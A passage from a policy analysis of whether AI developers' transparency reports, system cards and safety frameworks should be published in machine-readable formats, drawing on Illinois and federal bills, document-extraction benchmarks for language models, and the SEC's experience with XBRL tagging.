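The drafting history helps a little. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's earlier bill, SB 3312, introduced in February 2026, had the same system-card provision but no format rule. It drew heavily on California's law, and one passage still referred to reports to the "State of California". The format rule appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on May 19, ten days before the legislature passed the bill. The rule sits just before the system-card provision, which still mentions only paragraphs (1) and (2). Either the drafters meant to keep the format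 rule separate, or they inserted it into borrowed text and didn't revisit the sentence after it. A court would probably apply the words as written either way.

So the card itself has to meet the format rule. The law already requires developers to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, which makes it digitally accessible. If any file that opens on a computer were machine-readable, the format rule would add nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that make a provision useless. That should rule out a scanned PDF. A well-tagged PDF is a closer case, since it meets only the weak reading of the federal definition, and it isn't clear from the Illinois text whether the weak or the strong reading applies. The stated purpose, verification, supports requiring something more structured than a page of prose. A cautious developer could publish the PDF and put the four summaries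 in a separate data file next to it, with very little extra work.

California's law has no comparable format rule, and New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't appear to have one either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that New York's law provides rulemaking authority, so the state could add one.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing summaries

The federal clause, section 4(d)(2) of the FRONTIER Act, is almost identical to the Illinois clause, has the same stated purpose, and was probably taken from it. Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, after the Illinois legislature had passed its bill. The Future of Privacy Forum compared that draft with the state laws and listed what its transparency reports would contain, but did not mention a format. The clause was in the FRONTIER Act by July.

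If the drafters did copy the format clause, they didn't adapt it to the new text. It applies to "the summaries described in this subsection", but the subsection doesn't describe any. Illinois has two lists, one of basic facts and one of required summaries. The U.S. House of Representatives text merges them into a single list of eleven items and covers "information relating to" each. The word "summaries" first appears in the format clause.

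The clause has three possible readings. Read literally, it might apply to nothing, but a court would resist that. It might apply to the whole transparency report, on the theory that the report summarizes what the developer knows about the model. Or it might apply to the last four items, which cover risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework. The drafters probably meant this last reading, because those items are the Illinois summaries in slightly different words.

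Other slips in the bill support the idea that this was a drafting error. For example, the definitions are numbered, but several provisions refer to them by letter, as if an earlier version had lettered them. The sponsors could fix the clause by naming the items it covers.

The merged federal list also applies to every frontier developer, whereas in Illinois only large developers must write the summaries. This may matter little in practice, because the federal items concern assessments under a safety framework and only large developers must have one. The bill also has no provision deeming a system card compliant, so a developer couldn't make the Illinois argument about PDFs. The penalties could also be much higher. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, at up to $1 million, so a developer that left a report online in the wrong format for 30 days could in theory owe $30 million.

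Penalties on that scale make the Under Secretary's power over formats important. The power covers everything that developers must publish or submit under the bill's transparency and verification sections. The Under Secretary could therefore require structured incident reports, or even structured frameworks, although the machine-readable clause covers neither. But using the power is optional, and the bill sets no deadline for regulations on formats, though it sets 180-day deadlines for regulations on frameworks, the licensing of assessors and what counts as a modification. The format provisions don't seem to have been a priority for the sponsors, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves out both the machine-readable clause and the power to set formats.

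### A bill that would publish through a federal agency

Another House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), would instead direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules for large AI models. The rules would cover training data, computing power, intended uses, known limitations and performance on tests, including tests about weapons and cybersecurity. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on March 26, 2026.

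The bill would cover more companies than the frontier laws. A model would qualify if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or if it performed well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumers or civil rights. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

Each company would have to publish the information on its own website in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format". The FTC would also display substantially similar information for all the companies on a central website, in a machine-readable format. With separate versions, one document wouldn't have to serve both parents and researchers' software. The FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also develop a machine-readable template for small and new businesses, which larger companies could presumably copy.

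The bill doesn't define "machine-readable" either, but the omission matters less here because the FTC is a federal agency, and structured information that it publishes on its own website would be a public data asset. The OPEN Government Data Act would then apply to the central site directly, so a court wouldn't need to borrow the definition. H.R. 8094 also lets the FTC treat publication in a system card as compliance with some or all of its requirements. If the FTC did so, it would have to make sure that the central site didn't fill up with links to PDFs.

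The bill's official XML file is a good example of the standard. A tag marks the 26 in 10²⁶ as a superscript, so a program that reads the tags will get the threshold right.

Federal agencies already publish one kind of AI disclosure as data, inventories of the AI systems they use. OMB's combined inventory for 2024 is a CSV file with more than 1,700 entries. Some columns, such as the system's stage of development, take fixed values, and others, such as its purpose, hold free text. The Act applies to these inventories because agencies compile them. An entry might record that an agency uses a commercial chatbot to summarize documents, but it wouldn't include the developer's safety tests of the underlying model.

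## Processing without human intervention, now that language models read prose

Anyone can now give a language model a PDF and ask for a fact in it. If that counts as easy processing without human intervention, AI developers' PDFs may already meet the Act's standard, and requiring developers to publish anything more structured would mostly waste effort.

### Opening, extracting, interpreting and acting

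A computer can do at least four things with a document. In the earlier example, Example Labs reported, "The model completed 12 of 40 hacking exercises, with hints from the testers in three of them." A program opens the document when it displays the page. It extracts data when it returns 12, 40 and 3 and records what each number counts. It interprets the data when it works out what the numbers mean, for instance whether the model is close to a level the company considers dangerous. It acts when it does something as a result, such as adding the model to an official's inspection list.

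The Act's phrase, like the Illinois clause, must mean more than opening a file. It fairly clearly covers extraction, and the condition about semantic meaning implies that the program should keep the hints attached to the result. It covers interpretation only in part, because a file can contain everything the testers recorded, but judging whether 12 out of 40 is dangerous takes knowledge from outside the file. It does not cover acting on the result, because the definition describes a format and not how readers should use it.

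Du and Tang (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, a study of how AI models read company filings. They separate information that is available from information that is "addressable", meaning that a system can locate and reconstruct it, and both from information that a system can use correctly and back with evidence. A PDF on a website is available, so the dispute is about whether it is addressable.

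### The argument that structure is obsolete

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models can extract facts from a PDF about as well as a careful person can.
2. They can do it cheaply.
3. Whether a computer can "easily" process a format depends on the software that exists now, not on what existed in 2019.
4. So any legible PDF is already machine-readable in the Act's sense.

The premise about current software is hard to fault, since Congress named no technology and a format that was once difficult to process can become easy. But the same sentence of the Act adds "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost", and "ensuring" seems to call for a guarantee rather than good average accuracy. If somebody has to check the output before relying on it, the processing has required human intervention. The accuracy in the first premise therefore has to be very high.

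The premise about cost mostly holds. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 extraction systems, and the most accurate cost 41.2 cents a page. At that rate, processing a 200-page system card would cost about $82, which is trivial for a regulator overseeing a handful of companies. If a thousand researchers, journalists and customers each paid that, the total would be about $82,000.

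Labeled data can require more processing than prose when a model reads it. *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?*, a July 2026 pilot by the small consultancy Tesseract, found that a full file of labeled facts used 2.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the ordinary document. Labeled data reduces processing when a conventional program reads the file without a model.

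### Long documents, tables and charts

Tools have quickly become more accurate at reading documents. In mid-2025, *On the Comprehensibility of Multi-structured Financial Documents using LLMs and Pre-processing Tools* reported that GPT-4o answered 56 percent of questions about PDFs that mixed text, tables and charts. By November 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, many tools scored above 95 percent on most existing extraction benchmarks. The tests differ, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but 2025 models are a poor basis for judging the argument.

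Models struggled with long extraction tasks until recently, and sometimes still do. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (February 2026) tested models on filling in forms of 13 to 369 fields from PDFs. Leading models produced no valid output on the largest form, which was for financial reports. The amount of output predicted failure better than the length of the document did, so asking for fewer fields at a time might help.

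On a separate benchmark from July, also named *ExtractBench* (2026), the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9 percent on short documents to 27.9 percent on long ones, while LlamaExtract, a specialized tool, fell only from 96.6 to 94.4 percent. The drop on long documents therefore looks like a problem that engineering can solve.

Tables and charts are harder to assess because a high score can hide a serious mistake. If a tool copies a long page correctly except for changing 1,250 to 1,350, a measure of overall similarity barely changes. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring method that deducts at least ten points out of 100 for most errors of this kind, including a flipped negation or a value under the wrong column header. On 4,317 pages of text, tables, charts and forms, the best specialized tool scored 90.1 and the best general-purpose model 85.7. These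 scores leave room for errors that would matter in a safety report, although they are not percentages of facts read correctly.

*ExtractBench Pro* is the most demanding of these tests. It counts the documents that a system extracts without a single error, which is the closest measure to "without human intervention". The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 out of 100 without error.

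Extraction from ordinary PDFs should go better than that figure suggests, because the test documents are synthetic and Zhang and colleagues kept making them harder until most of their pilot systems failed. LlamaIndex employees wrote both November benchmarks, and the company sells LlamaExtract, so it benefits if people think extraction is difficult. To their credit, they report that two general-purpose agents beat their own product on accuracy.

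The kind of error the agents made may matter more than how often they made it, because they had trouble applying definitions that a document sets for itself, and AI developers' safety documents rely on their own definitions of words like "high" and "critical". Even at 95 percent accuracy, about five of every 100 values extracted from a report would be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

### The same filings with and without labels

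Many listed companies publish their accounts both as ordinary text and with the figures labelled in XBRL, a format that ties each number to its meaning, period and unit. Three studies compared the two directly by giving models the same reports with and without the labels.

Du and Tang asked six models 432 numerical questions about 97 filings. They counted an answer as correct only if the value and unit were right and the cited evidence supported it. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor, and three colleagues asked a model for 26 figures from a sample of 5,000 annual reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Lugo reports their overall error rates in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. Tesseract gave one mid-sized open model 21 tasks on the reports of three British companies and ran each task three times. It was the only one of the three studies to test PDFs.

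| Share of answers correct | XBRL | Web page (HTML) | Plain text | PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Tang | 94% | 47% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Markelevich | 91% | 84% | 82% | Not tested |
| Tesseract, extraction tasks | 89% | 80% | Not tested | 87% |

The labeled data did best in all three, but the margin varied from huge to negligible. In Tesseract's comparison, XBRL produced 40 correct answers out of 45 and PDF produced 39.

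The reason for Du and Tang's large gap partly supports the argument against structure. Their models saw only excerpts of web pages, about 1,700 words per question, chosen by a keyword search. For almost a fifth of the questions, the excerpt lacked something the model needed. When the researchers supplied only the facts that contained the answer, accuracy reached 99.5 percent in ordinary text, 99.6 percent in XBRL and 99.3 percent in a plain JSON file with named fields. The models could read text well once somebody had found the relevant passage, and the labels helped by making each fact easier to find.

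The models in that study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also much weaker than today's, and a current agent that searches a whole document repeatedly would presumably close much of the gap. All the questions were about numbers, so the results are weak evidence about narrative findings.

Markelevich and colleagues also found that models make fewer errors of scale with XBRL. A table may show 4,200 under a heading that says "in millions", and a model that misses the heading is wrong by a factor of a million. These errors affected 8.16 percent of answers from plain text and 5.81 percent from HTML, but only 0.11 percent from XBRL, where companies enter the full amount in dollars. For figures in the notes to the accounts, the overall error rate was 28 percent with HTML and 7 percent with XBRL. Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Gemini made more mistakes in some areas. The summary appeared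 on the website of XBRL US, which promotes the format, but the large sample makes the result hard to dismiss.

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested whether software can catch such mistakes without a person, using ten small open models and 1,000 questions about American filings. Each model saw three pages and had to give the number, its page and an exact quotation containing it, which a program then checked. The best result was 84.5 percent.

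Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check. In the basic setup, 57 percent of these had the wrong scale or unit, and another 30 percent came from the wrong column or period of the right line. In one case, a model looking for Bank of America's change in derivatives picked the wrong figure from a genuine line of four. Telling a model that its answer had failed a check and letting it try again never reduced the number of undetected errors. Some models found another line that contained their wrong number.

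These ten models are far weaker than the best available, so their accuracy rates don't carry over to stronger ones. Across the ten, accuracy was 79 percent for current figures in the main financial statements but 41 percent for numbers in prose. That gap is still a concern for AI developers' documents, because many of a system card's findings appear in prose.

Nandula could measure this only because companies had labeled their own figures, so the models' answers could be checked against those labels. System cards have no such labels, so anyone who wants to know how accurately a model reads one has to check by hand.

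### Scoring AI developers' documents

Interpretation is harder to test than extraction, because careful people disagree about the right answer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Two researchers made the initial scores and two more reviewed them. Each of the 780 results came with a quotation and reasons. The researchers still warned that "reasonable evaluators might disagree" about whether a passage meets a criterion.

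Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. They say their ranking differs from others because they focus on explicit commitments, while other assessments also count things like published safety research.

A model that scored the same frameworks could match one of these assessments and contradict the other without misreading anything. Its scores would be useful if it showed the passage behind each one, as the researchers did, but they would still be opinions. Labeled fields wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because people disagree about how much a commitment is worth, not where it appears.

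### Whose statement is an extracted number?

Even if models soon read PDFs almost perfectly, two models, or two runs of one model, could still return different values for the same fact. When Tesseract repeated identical prompts, the answers agreed exactly between 27.8 and 66.7 percent of the time, depending on the format. No format made the model consistent, so the PDF isn't really the cause. A conventional program gets the same value every time it looks up a labeled field, but it can't do this with prose. An official could run several models and refer disagreements to a person. This would require human intervention, and though it would probably catch many errors, it would miss the ones that models tend to share.

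Even a language model that reads prose well can't turn its own inference into a statement by the company. In the Example Labs sentence, the testers gave hints "in three of them", which could mean three of the 12 exercises the tested model completed or three of the 40 it attempted. It therefore completed anywhere from 9 to 12 without help. A language model asked for that number will probably give just one, and a newspaper may print it. Example Labs can truthfully reply that it never said so, and a regulator can hardly penalize the company for somebody else's inference. If the company had to fill in a field for exercises completed without hints, it would have to choose a number, and that number would be its own statement.

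Defenders of the PDF can reply that the prose remains the official version and that a model can quote it next to every value. Quoting the prose helps with disputes about what the document says, but it doesn't show which meaning is intended when a sentence has two.

A more promising reply is that the developer can run the model instead of leaving that to readers. The model drafts the fields from the prose, and an employee who knows the tests confirms or corrects them before publication. The work is then done once rather than once per reader, and the company is responsible for the result. This seems like the right approach, but it concedes that structure is not obsolete. If models reduce the work of reading prose, they also reduce the work of filling in fields, which weakens the usual complaint about the burden of structured reporting.

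Someone would need to check the drafts carefully. XBRL International, which maintains the format, reported that 2025 models were fairly good at finding the facts in financial text, scoring up to 72 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and false finds. But they matched at most 17 percent of the facts to the right XBRL label. XBRL has thousands of labels, many of them nearly alike, so matching facts to a short list of labels for safety summaries should be much easier. A hurried employee might also approve whatever the model produces, leaving the company answerable for numbers that nobody had properly checked.

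Omissions are also harder to detect in prose. A simple program can report an empty required field, but establishing that a 200-page PDF never mentions outside evaluators requires reading all of it and considering every phrase that could refer to them. Models also sometimes invent information that is missing. Nandula included 125 questions whose answers were not in the pages, and each of the ten models correctly marked between 77.6 and 100 percent of them "not found". In total, 73 invented answers passed every check because they came with real quotations that answered a different question.

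One way to detect omissions in prose is to give a strong model a checklist and have it look for each item. This would probably work well for the four kinds of summary that Illinois requires, but a checklist with one entry per required item is already most of a schema. Structured disclosures are limited too, because an empty field reveals an omission only if somebody thought to create that field, while a model that reads prose can look for things nobody anticipated.

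### What the Commerce Department recommends

The federal government's most detailed answer to the argument, the Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), supports the opposite conclusion. A working group of federal data specialists published it on January 16, 2025, the day after OMB issued M-25-05. In the opening message, the department's chief data officer, Oliver Wise, wrote that "machine-readability" is "no longer sufficient" now that people use AI tools to interpret public data, and called for data that are also "machine-understandable", with their meaning and context preserved. On this view, language models make structure more important, since a model may output a confident guess when a definition or unit is missing.

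The working group's recommendations go well beyond file types. Publishers should:

- define every field in a data dictionary, and describe its type, its precision and its relationship to other fields
- include margins of error
- give each dataset a permanent identifier, and explain what changed between versions
- document the data's intended use, origins, limitations and known biases
- mark a missing value as unknown instead of leaving the field out, and distinguish data that nobody collected for a particular reason from data lost through error
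- offer both direct downloads and an interface through which programs can request specific values

For Example Labs, this would mean publishing the 12 with a note on whether it includes exercises in which testers gave hints. If the company didn't know how many hints the testers gave, it would keep the field and enter "unknown", so that readers could tell it hadn't just forgotten to report the number.

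The working group also advised against using PDFs for data or documentation, because of their complex layouts and the errors that text recognition introduces. This is now the most outdated part of its advice, because the models of late 2026 handle layouts far better than those the group knew. The group had also relied on workshops and 37 public submissions, not on experiments. Its advice on definitions, versions and missing values is less outdated, because it concerns information that a PDF or a data file may not contain. The group also recommended documentation in both human-readable and machine-readable form, including long-form written documentation.

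Wise presented all this as an advance on the Act's standard, but much of it arguably spells out in practical terms what the Act already requires about semantic meaning.

The recommendations apply to the department's own data and place no duty on AI developers. They could still become relevant to developers, since the Under Secretary who would set formats under the FRONTIER Act would work in the same department.

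## Keeping meaning intact when prose becomes fields

American public companies have filed their accounts as labeled data in the XBRL format since 2009. Their filings are probably the best test of the Act's condition that "no semantic meaning is lost", because they contain both figures and long explanatory notes. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) uses the Act's definition of "machine-readable" and treats XBRL as meeting it.

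### One revenue figure

Tesla's annual report for 2021 gives the number 1,052 for automotive leasing revenue. A person reading the table learns what the number means from the row label, the column heading and a note that the amounts are in millions. A program needs all of this spelled out. Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, reproduces the code behind the number, which contains the following:

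| Part of the meaning | What the file records |
|---|---|
| Value | 1,052 million |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Precision | Rounded to the nearest million |
| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2020 |
| Company | Tesla, by its SEC registration number |
| Part of the business | Automotive leasing, a category that Tesla defined |
| What the number measures | Revenue from contracts with customers, excluding certain taxes |

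The figure is for 2020 but appears in the 2021 report because companies repeat earlier years' figures for comparison. A program that took the date from the report's cover would be wrong by a year. Tsai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging*, add that a program must also identify the figure's sign, since a negative loss is a gain.

Any careful publisher could fill in the first five rows. The last row depends on other people's work, because Tesla took that label, called a tag, from a standard list that American companies share. The SEC's 2009 rule explains that the list can define a concept, point to the accounting standard behind it and record how it relates to other concepts (inventory, for example, is part of current assets). Two companies that use the same tag are therefore claiming to have measured the same thing. But Tesla made up the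 leasing category, and nothing in the file shows whether it matches another carmaker's.

### Standard tags, company tags and blocks of text

The SEC's tagging rule comes close to putting the Act's condition into practice. Under eCFR's *Interactive Data File submissions*, nothing in the company's report may be "changed, deleted, or summarized" in the data. A standard tag is appropriate only if its definition matches the information. If no standard tag matches, and the difference is more than the wording of the label, the company must create its own, usually called a custom tag.

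The SEC requires a company to tag each complete note to its accounts as a single block of text, and to tag every amount inside the note separately. Tagging individual narrative statements is optional. In effect, the SEC applies the strong reading of "machine-readable" (a defined field for each fact) to numbers, and the weak reading (correct and complete text) to prose. A program can use these tags to collect every company's note on lawsuits, but someone still has to read the notes to learn which companies expect to lose.

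Before the SEC adopted its 2009 rule, IBM, Intel and others warned that detailed tagging of notes could produce more custom tags than expected, and that these might not be comparable. They seem to have been right to worry. XBRL US (2020), which promotes the format, reports that among companies filing under international accounting standards, custom tags made up 19 percent of tags in the main statements in 2019, but 42 percent once the notes were included.

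In the main financial statements of companies using American accounting standards, the share of custom tags changed fairly little between 2014 and 2020. Compliance Week reported an average of 20 percent in 2014 and 19 percent in 2016. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses, puts it at 17 percent in 2019 and between 19 and 21 percent in 2020, depending on the type of company. It has mostly fallen since, though the largest companies' rate was flat in 2024. XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) treats the decline as a sign of maturity.

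Tsai and colleagues found 446,338 distinct tags among 11.4 million tagged numbers from sentences in nearly 110,000 filings. Only about 3,400 remained after they grouped all the custom tags together and did the same with standard tags that appeared fewer than 100 times.

Some custom tags were unnecessary. *FinTagging* (2025) summarizes work by Wang and colleagues, who used software to compare the wording of nearly 200,000 custom tags with the standard list and found plausible equivalents for a substantial proportion. However, similar wording is weak evidence of identical meaning. Researchers can also count a custom tag's amount under the broader tag above it, a method described in *treatment of custom tags*. This keeps the total but loses the detail that led the company to create the tag.

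A low custom rate isn't always a good sign either, because a company can lower its rate by choosing the nearest standard tag for something that doesn't quite fit. Its data will then look more comparable than they are, whereas a reader who sees a custom tag at least knows that something is different.

### Errors that arithmetic can and can't catch

Financial accounts have an advantage over most prose because their numbers have to add up. Martin checked 104,408 totals in 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies. As filed, 87.7 percent exactly equaled the sum of their declared parts. In most of the failures, a part had no number for that period. Among totals with every part present, 98.7 percent added up after allowing for rounding and breakdowns.

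The SEC's filing system accepts a report even if a total is wrong, but companies can run free checks beforehand. The checks flag errors such as a negative cost or a breakdown that disagrees with its total (*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, 2026). The first set of checks covered 1.9 million data points in early 2016, and XBRL US (2016), which publishes the checks, reported 64 percent fewer errors of the kinds they flag than a year earlier. The figure is old and comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it believable.

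Other errors attach correct figures to the wrong lines. Palantir did this with three years of cash-flow figures in its report for 2021, and moved them back in 2023. Martin's method found only four such swaps in the random sample, so they appear to be rare. They would be harder to find in a safety disclosure, where an entry such as "risk level: low" isn't part of any sum that could be checked.

A line's meaning can also change without anyone making a mistake. In its 2021 report, Apple listed a net outflow of $126 million under "other" financing activities for 2020. A year later, it listed an inflow of $754 million for the same line and year, because it had moved $880 million in proceeds from issuing stock into that line. Companies explain such changes in a sentence of prose, if at all. Martin estimates that 194 of the 200 companies split, merged or otherwise reshaped a line at some point.

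Martin can reconstruct what happened because companies restate earlier years under the new arrangement. If an AI developer redefined "high risk" between two models, readers would have no such overlap unless the developer also reported the older model's result under the new definition.

### What tagging costs and who benefits

Tagging is cheap for companies. The SEC cites a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies that found a median cost of $2,500 a year for outsourcing all of the tagging. The median was higher, at $7,500 per quarterly report, in another 2018 survey of 139 Nasdaq-listed and other companies, probably because many of them were larger. The agency's 2023 estimate for software and outside services was $1,500 to $5,000 a year for smaller filers and $5,000 to $30,000 for larger ones.

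Staff time is more disputed. The SEC assumes 53 hours per filing. A 2025 XBRL US survey found an average of about 22 hours, but only 26 companies took part and the SEC kept its estimate.

These sums would be small for a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue, but they cover only the cost of applying existing tags. The SEC also pays to develop tag lists and update its filing system, and an AI regulator would have to start without a list.

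The evidence on XBRL's benefits is favorable but mixed. SEC staff cite studies that link it to more informative stock prices, a smaller advantage for insiders and lower audit fees. Hui Du and Kean Wu (2018) compared filings with and without XBRL and found shorter reporting delays at larger companies but not at the smallest. The staff cite several studies as evidence of closer monitoring by analysts and one, by Lambert and colleagues (2019), as evidence against it. They also cite contrary findings on XBRL's early effect on markets (Blankespoor and colleagues, 2014) and on its main expected benefit, making companies' reports more comparable (Dhole and colleagues, 2015).

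The staff mostly give the direction of these effects without their size, so it's hard to tell how much they matter. The SEC phased in the mandate over three years, starting with about 500 companies, which let researchers compare companies that had to tag with companies that didn't yet. But the first group was the largest companies, and they started tagging just after a financial crisis.

Few professionals used the data directly, at least in the early years. In a 2016 survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, about 45 percent of respondents had heard of XBRL, and about 23 percent of those, or roughly one in ten of all respondents, used it for companies' periodic reports. The survey probably understates the format's reach, since people also use it through data vendors without knowing it. As Lugo reported, language models now also make fewer errors when they read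 the tagged version.

The timing of tagged data also mattered. Mutual funds could file it up to 15 business days after the ordinary web version, and Morningstar, a large data company, told the SEC that it extracted the information from the web version because investors wouldn't wait. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) ended the delay. If an AI developer posted its system card on release day and the data file three weeks later, most journalists and customers would presumably have finished using the card by then.

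### Hedges, conditions and exceptions

Safety summaries are mostly the kind of material that XBRL leaves in blocks. Suppose Example Labs writes, "We found no evidence that the model gives novices meaningful help with making a pathogen, although we tested it for only two weeks and the results might differ if a user fine-tuned it."

On the weak reading, the company can put the whole sentence in a field called biological_risk_summary. This loses nothing, and a program can pull that field from every developer's file, but someone still has to interpret the text.

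On the strong reading, the company has to break the sentence up:

| Words in the sentence | Possible field | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| "no evidence" | evidence_found: no | The difference between finding no evidence and showing that the model is safe |
| "novices" | user_skill: novice | Who counts as a novice, unless developers share a definition |
| "meaningful help" | help_level: below_threshold | Where the company drew the line, and why |
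| "only two weeks" | test_days: 14 | The company's admission that this was short |
| "might differ if a user fine-tuned it" | fine_tuning_tested: no | The warning that fine-tuning could change the result |

Example Labs could add fields for most of what is missing, such as its threshold, a rating of its own confidence and the conditions under which the result might not hold. Each field would need a definition that other developers accept, and many would apply to only one or two reports. Schema designers naturally start with what every report contains, such as a result and a date. Hedges, conditions and exceptions vary between reports, so they tend to be left out first.

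If a schema drops a qualification, even at random, the remaining claim nearly always sounds firmer than the original. In a yes/no field, "We found no evidence in two weeks of testing, and fine-tuning might change this" becomes "no". A regulator that compared developers by this field would treat a company that tested for two weeks the same as one that tested for six months.

Some hedges can be kept as fields. XBRL records the precision of each figure, including Tesla's 1,052, by noting how far the company rounded it. This works because rounding means the same thing at every company. A margin of error on a test score could work the same way. But words like "meaningful" and "might" have no common scale, so turning them into fields means inventing one.

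A law that says only "machine-readable" may let a developer avoid all this work by putting the whole sentence in one field.

### Fields and prose together

Disclosures could include both fields and text, so that programs can read the fields and people can read the qualifications in the text. The SEC has taken this approach from the start. At first, companies tagged a separate copy of their accounts. A 2018 rule, which took effect in stages, requires them to put the tags inside the document that people read, in a format called Inline XBRL. Many commenters on the rule expected this to reduce discrepancies.

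Inline tagging suits numbers and whole paragraphs because the tag goes around the printed text, so the company doesn't type it twice. It works less well for an entry like `evidence_found: no`, because the word "no" may not appear anywhere in the text. Someone at the company has interpreted a paragraph to produce that entry, so it is a separate statement that can conflict with the paragraph.

If the field contains "no" but page 140 of the system card describes one tester who got usable instructions after several attempts, which version governs?

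Under the SEC's 2009 rule for company accounts, the ordinary document was the official filing, and the tagged file had to match it. If the tagged file had a major technical error, the filing system would hold it back and still publish the document. For about two years, ending no later than October 2014, each company had limited liability for its tags if it had tried in good faith to comply and fixed mistakes promptly. A correction within 24 hours of discovering the mistake counted as prompt.

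The SEC refused to attach a warning that people shouldn't rely on the data, reasoning that if the data were unreliable "they would have little value". But it exempted the tags from executive certification and auditor review, and it kept both exemptions in 2018, although the CFA Institute reported that 77 percent of members in a survey wanted someone to check the tags. Workiva, which commented on the rule, argued that nobody could audit them, because choosing a tag is subjective and no accounting standard covers the choice. If Workiva is right about financial data, its argument applies even more clearly to a one-word answer about biological weapons in an AI safety disclosure.

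The official version also matters less in practice than in law, because software that reads only the tags will repeat a wrong entry to all its users, few of whom will check the document.

The machine-readable clauses in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act don't address conflicts between a document and its data file. Illinois may have reversed the SEC's order of precedence, because its clause requires the summaries themselves to be machine-readable. If a developer posts both a PDF and a data file, and the PDF isn't machine-readable, the data file is the legally required statement and the PDF is an extra.

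If the prose governs when the two conflict, a developer can fill the fields with flattering answers and leave the qualifications in prose that software doesn't process. If the fields govern, the qualifications lose their legal weight, and the company's lawyers will favor the vaguest value on the list. A better rule would probably hold the developer responsible for both. The prose would count as the fuller statement, each field would cite the passage it came from, and knowingly leaving a mismatch uncorrected would be a violation. XBRL has worked in a fairly similar way since the limits on liability expired.

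### Definitions came before the format

XBRL labeled concepts that accountants had already defined, so its designers didn't have to define terms such as revenue. American companies had followed common accounting standards for decades, auditors checked that they did, and the tag list could point to the relevant standard.

Tagging worked best where reports were most alike. After the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, began collecting tagged reports from banks, the share that failed to meet its filing requirements fell from 30 percent to zero, and each of its analysts could review 10 to 33 percent more banks. The SEC cited these results in 2009 but expected smaller gains for itself, because bank reports are more structured and less varied than company accounts.

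AI safety reports vary much more than company accounts. Developers have no common definition of "meaningful help" or a "novice", and they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If companies with shared accounting standards still needed custom tags for about a fifth of the lines in their main statements, AI developers would presumably need them for most of what they report. Their files would be valid and a program could read every field, but it couldn't compare one company's findings with another's.

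A format might push developers to agree. SEC staff cite research by Elizabeth Blankespoor (2019), which found that companies disclosed more numbers after XBRL became mandatory, apparently because outsiders could monitor them more easily. A similar effect on AI developers might be welcome, but it could also lead them to prefer tests that produce a simple score over open-ended work that may reveal more, such as having experts spend weeks trying to misuse a model.

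A regulator could require fields for items with settled meanings, such as dates and counts, and labeled blocks of text for the rest. Developers could add their own fields if they published the definitions, and the regulator could later adopt those that several companies needed. The SEC took a similar approach when it had companies tag each financial-statement note as a single block in the first year and tag the amounts inside the notes later. Those companies mainly needed practice with the software, but AI developers would also need time to agree on what their terms mean.

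## Safety frameworks as structured data

A safety framework contains more prose and fewer numbers than most company accounts, so it is a hard test for the Act's standard. The framework also matters more than the other disclosures because developers assess their models under it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Frameworks that a program could read and compare would help a regulator find out what each company has promised.

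### What the frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for shared elements in the published policies of 12 companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine:

| Element | What it covers | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The point at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards | 9 |
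| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
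| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy changes | 12 |

These would make reasonable headings for a schema. The laws have similar headings. CSIS found that risk assessment and risk mitigation recur across the schemes it compared, and nearly all of them also require security measures. Even a yes or no under each heading would be of some use, because a program could then pick out Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI as the companies that had no conditions for halting development as of December 2025.

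However, the contents under these shared headings differ widely. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which most of the others leave out.

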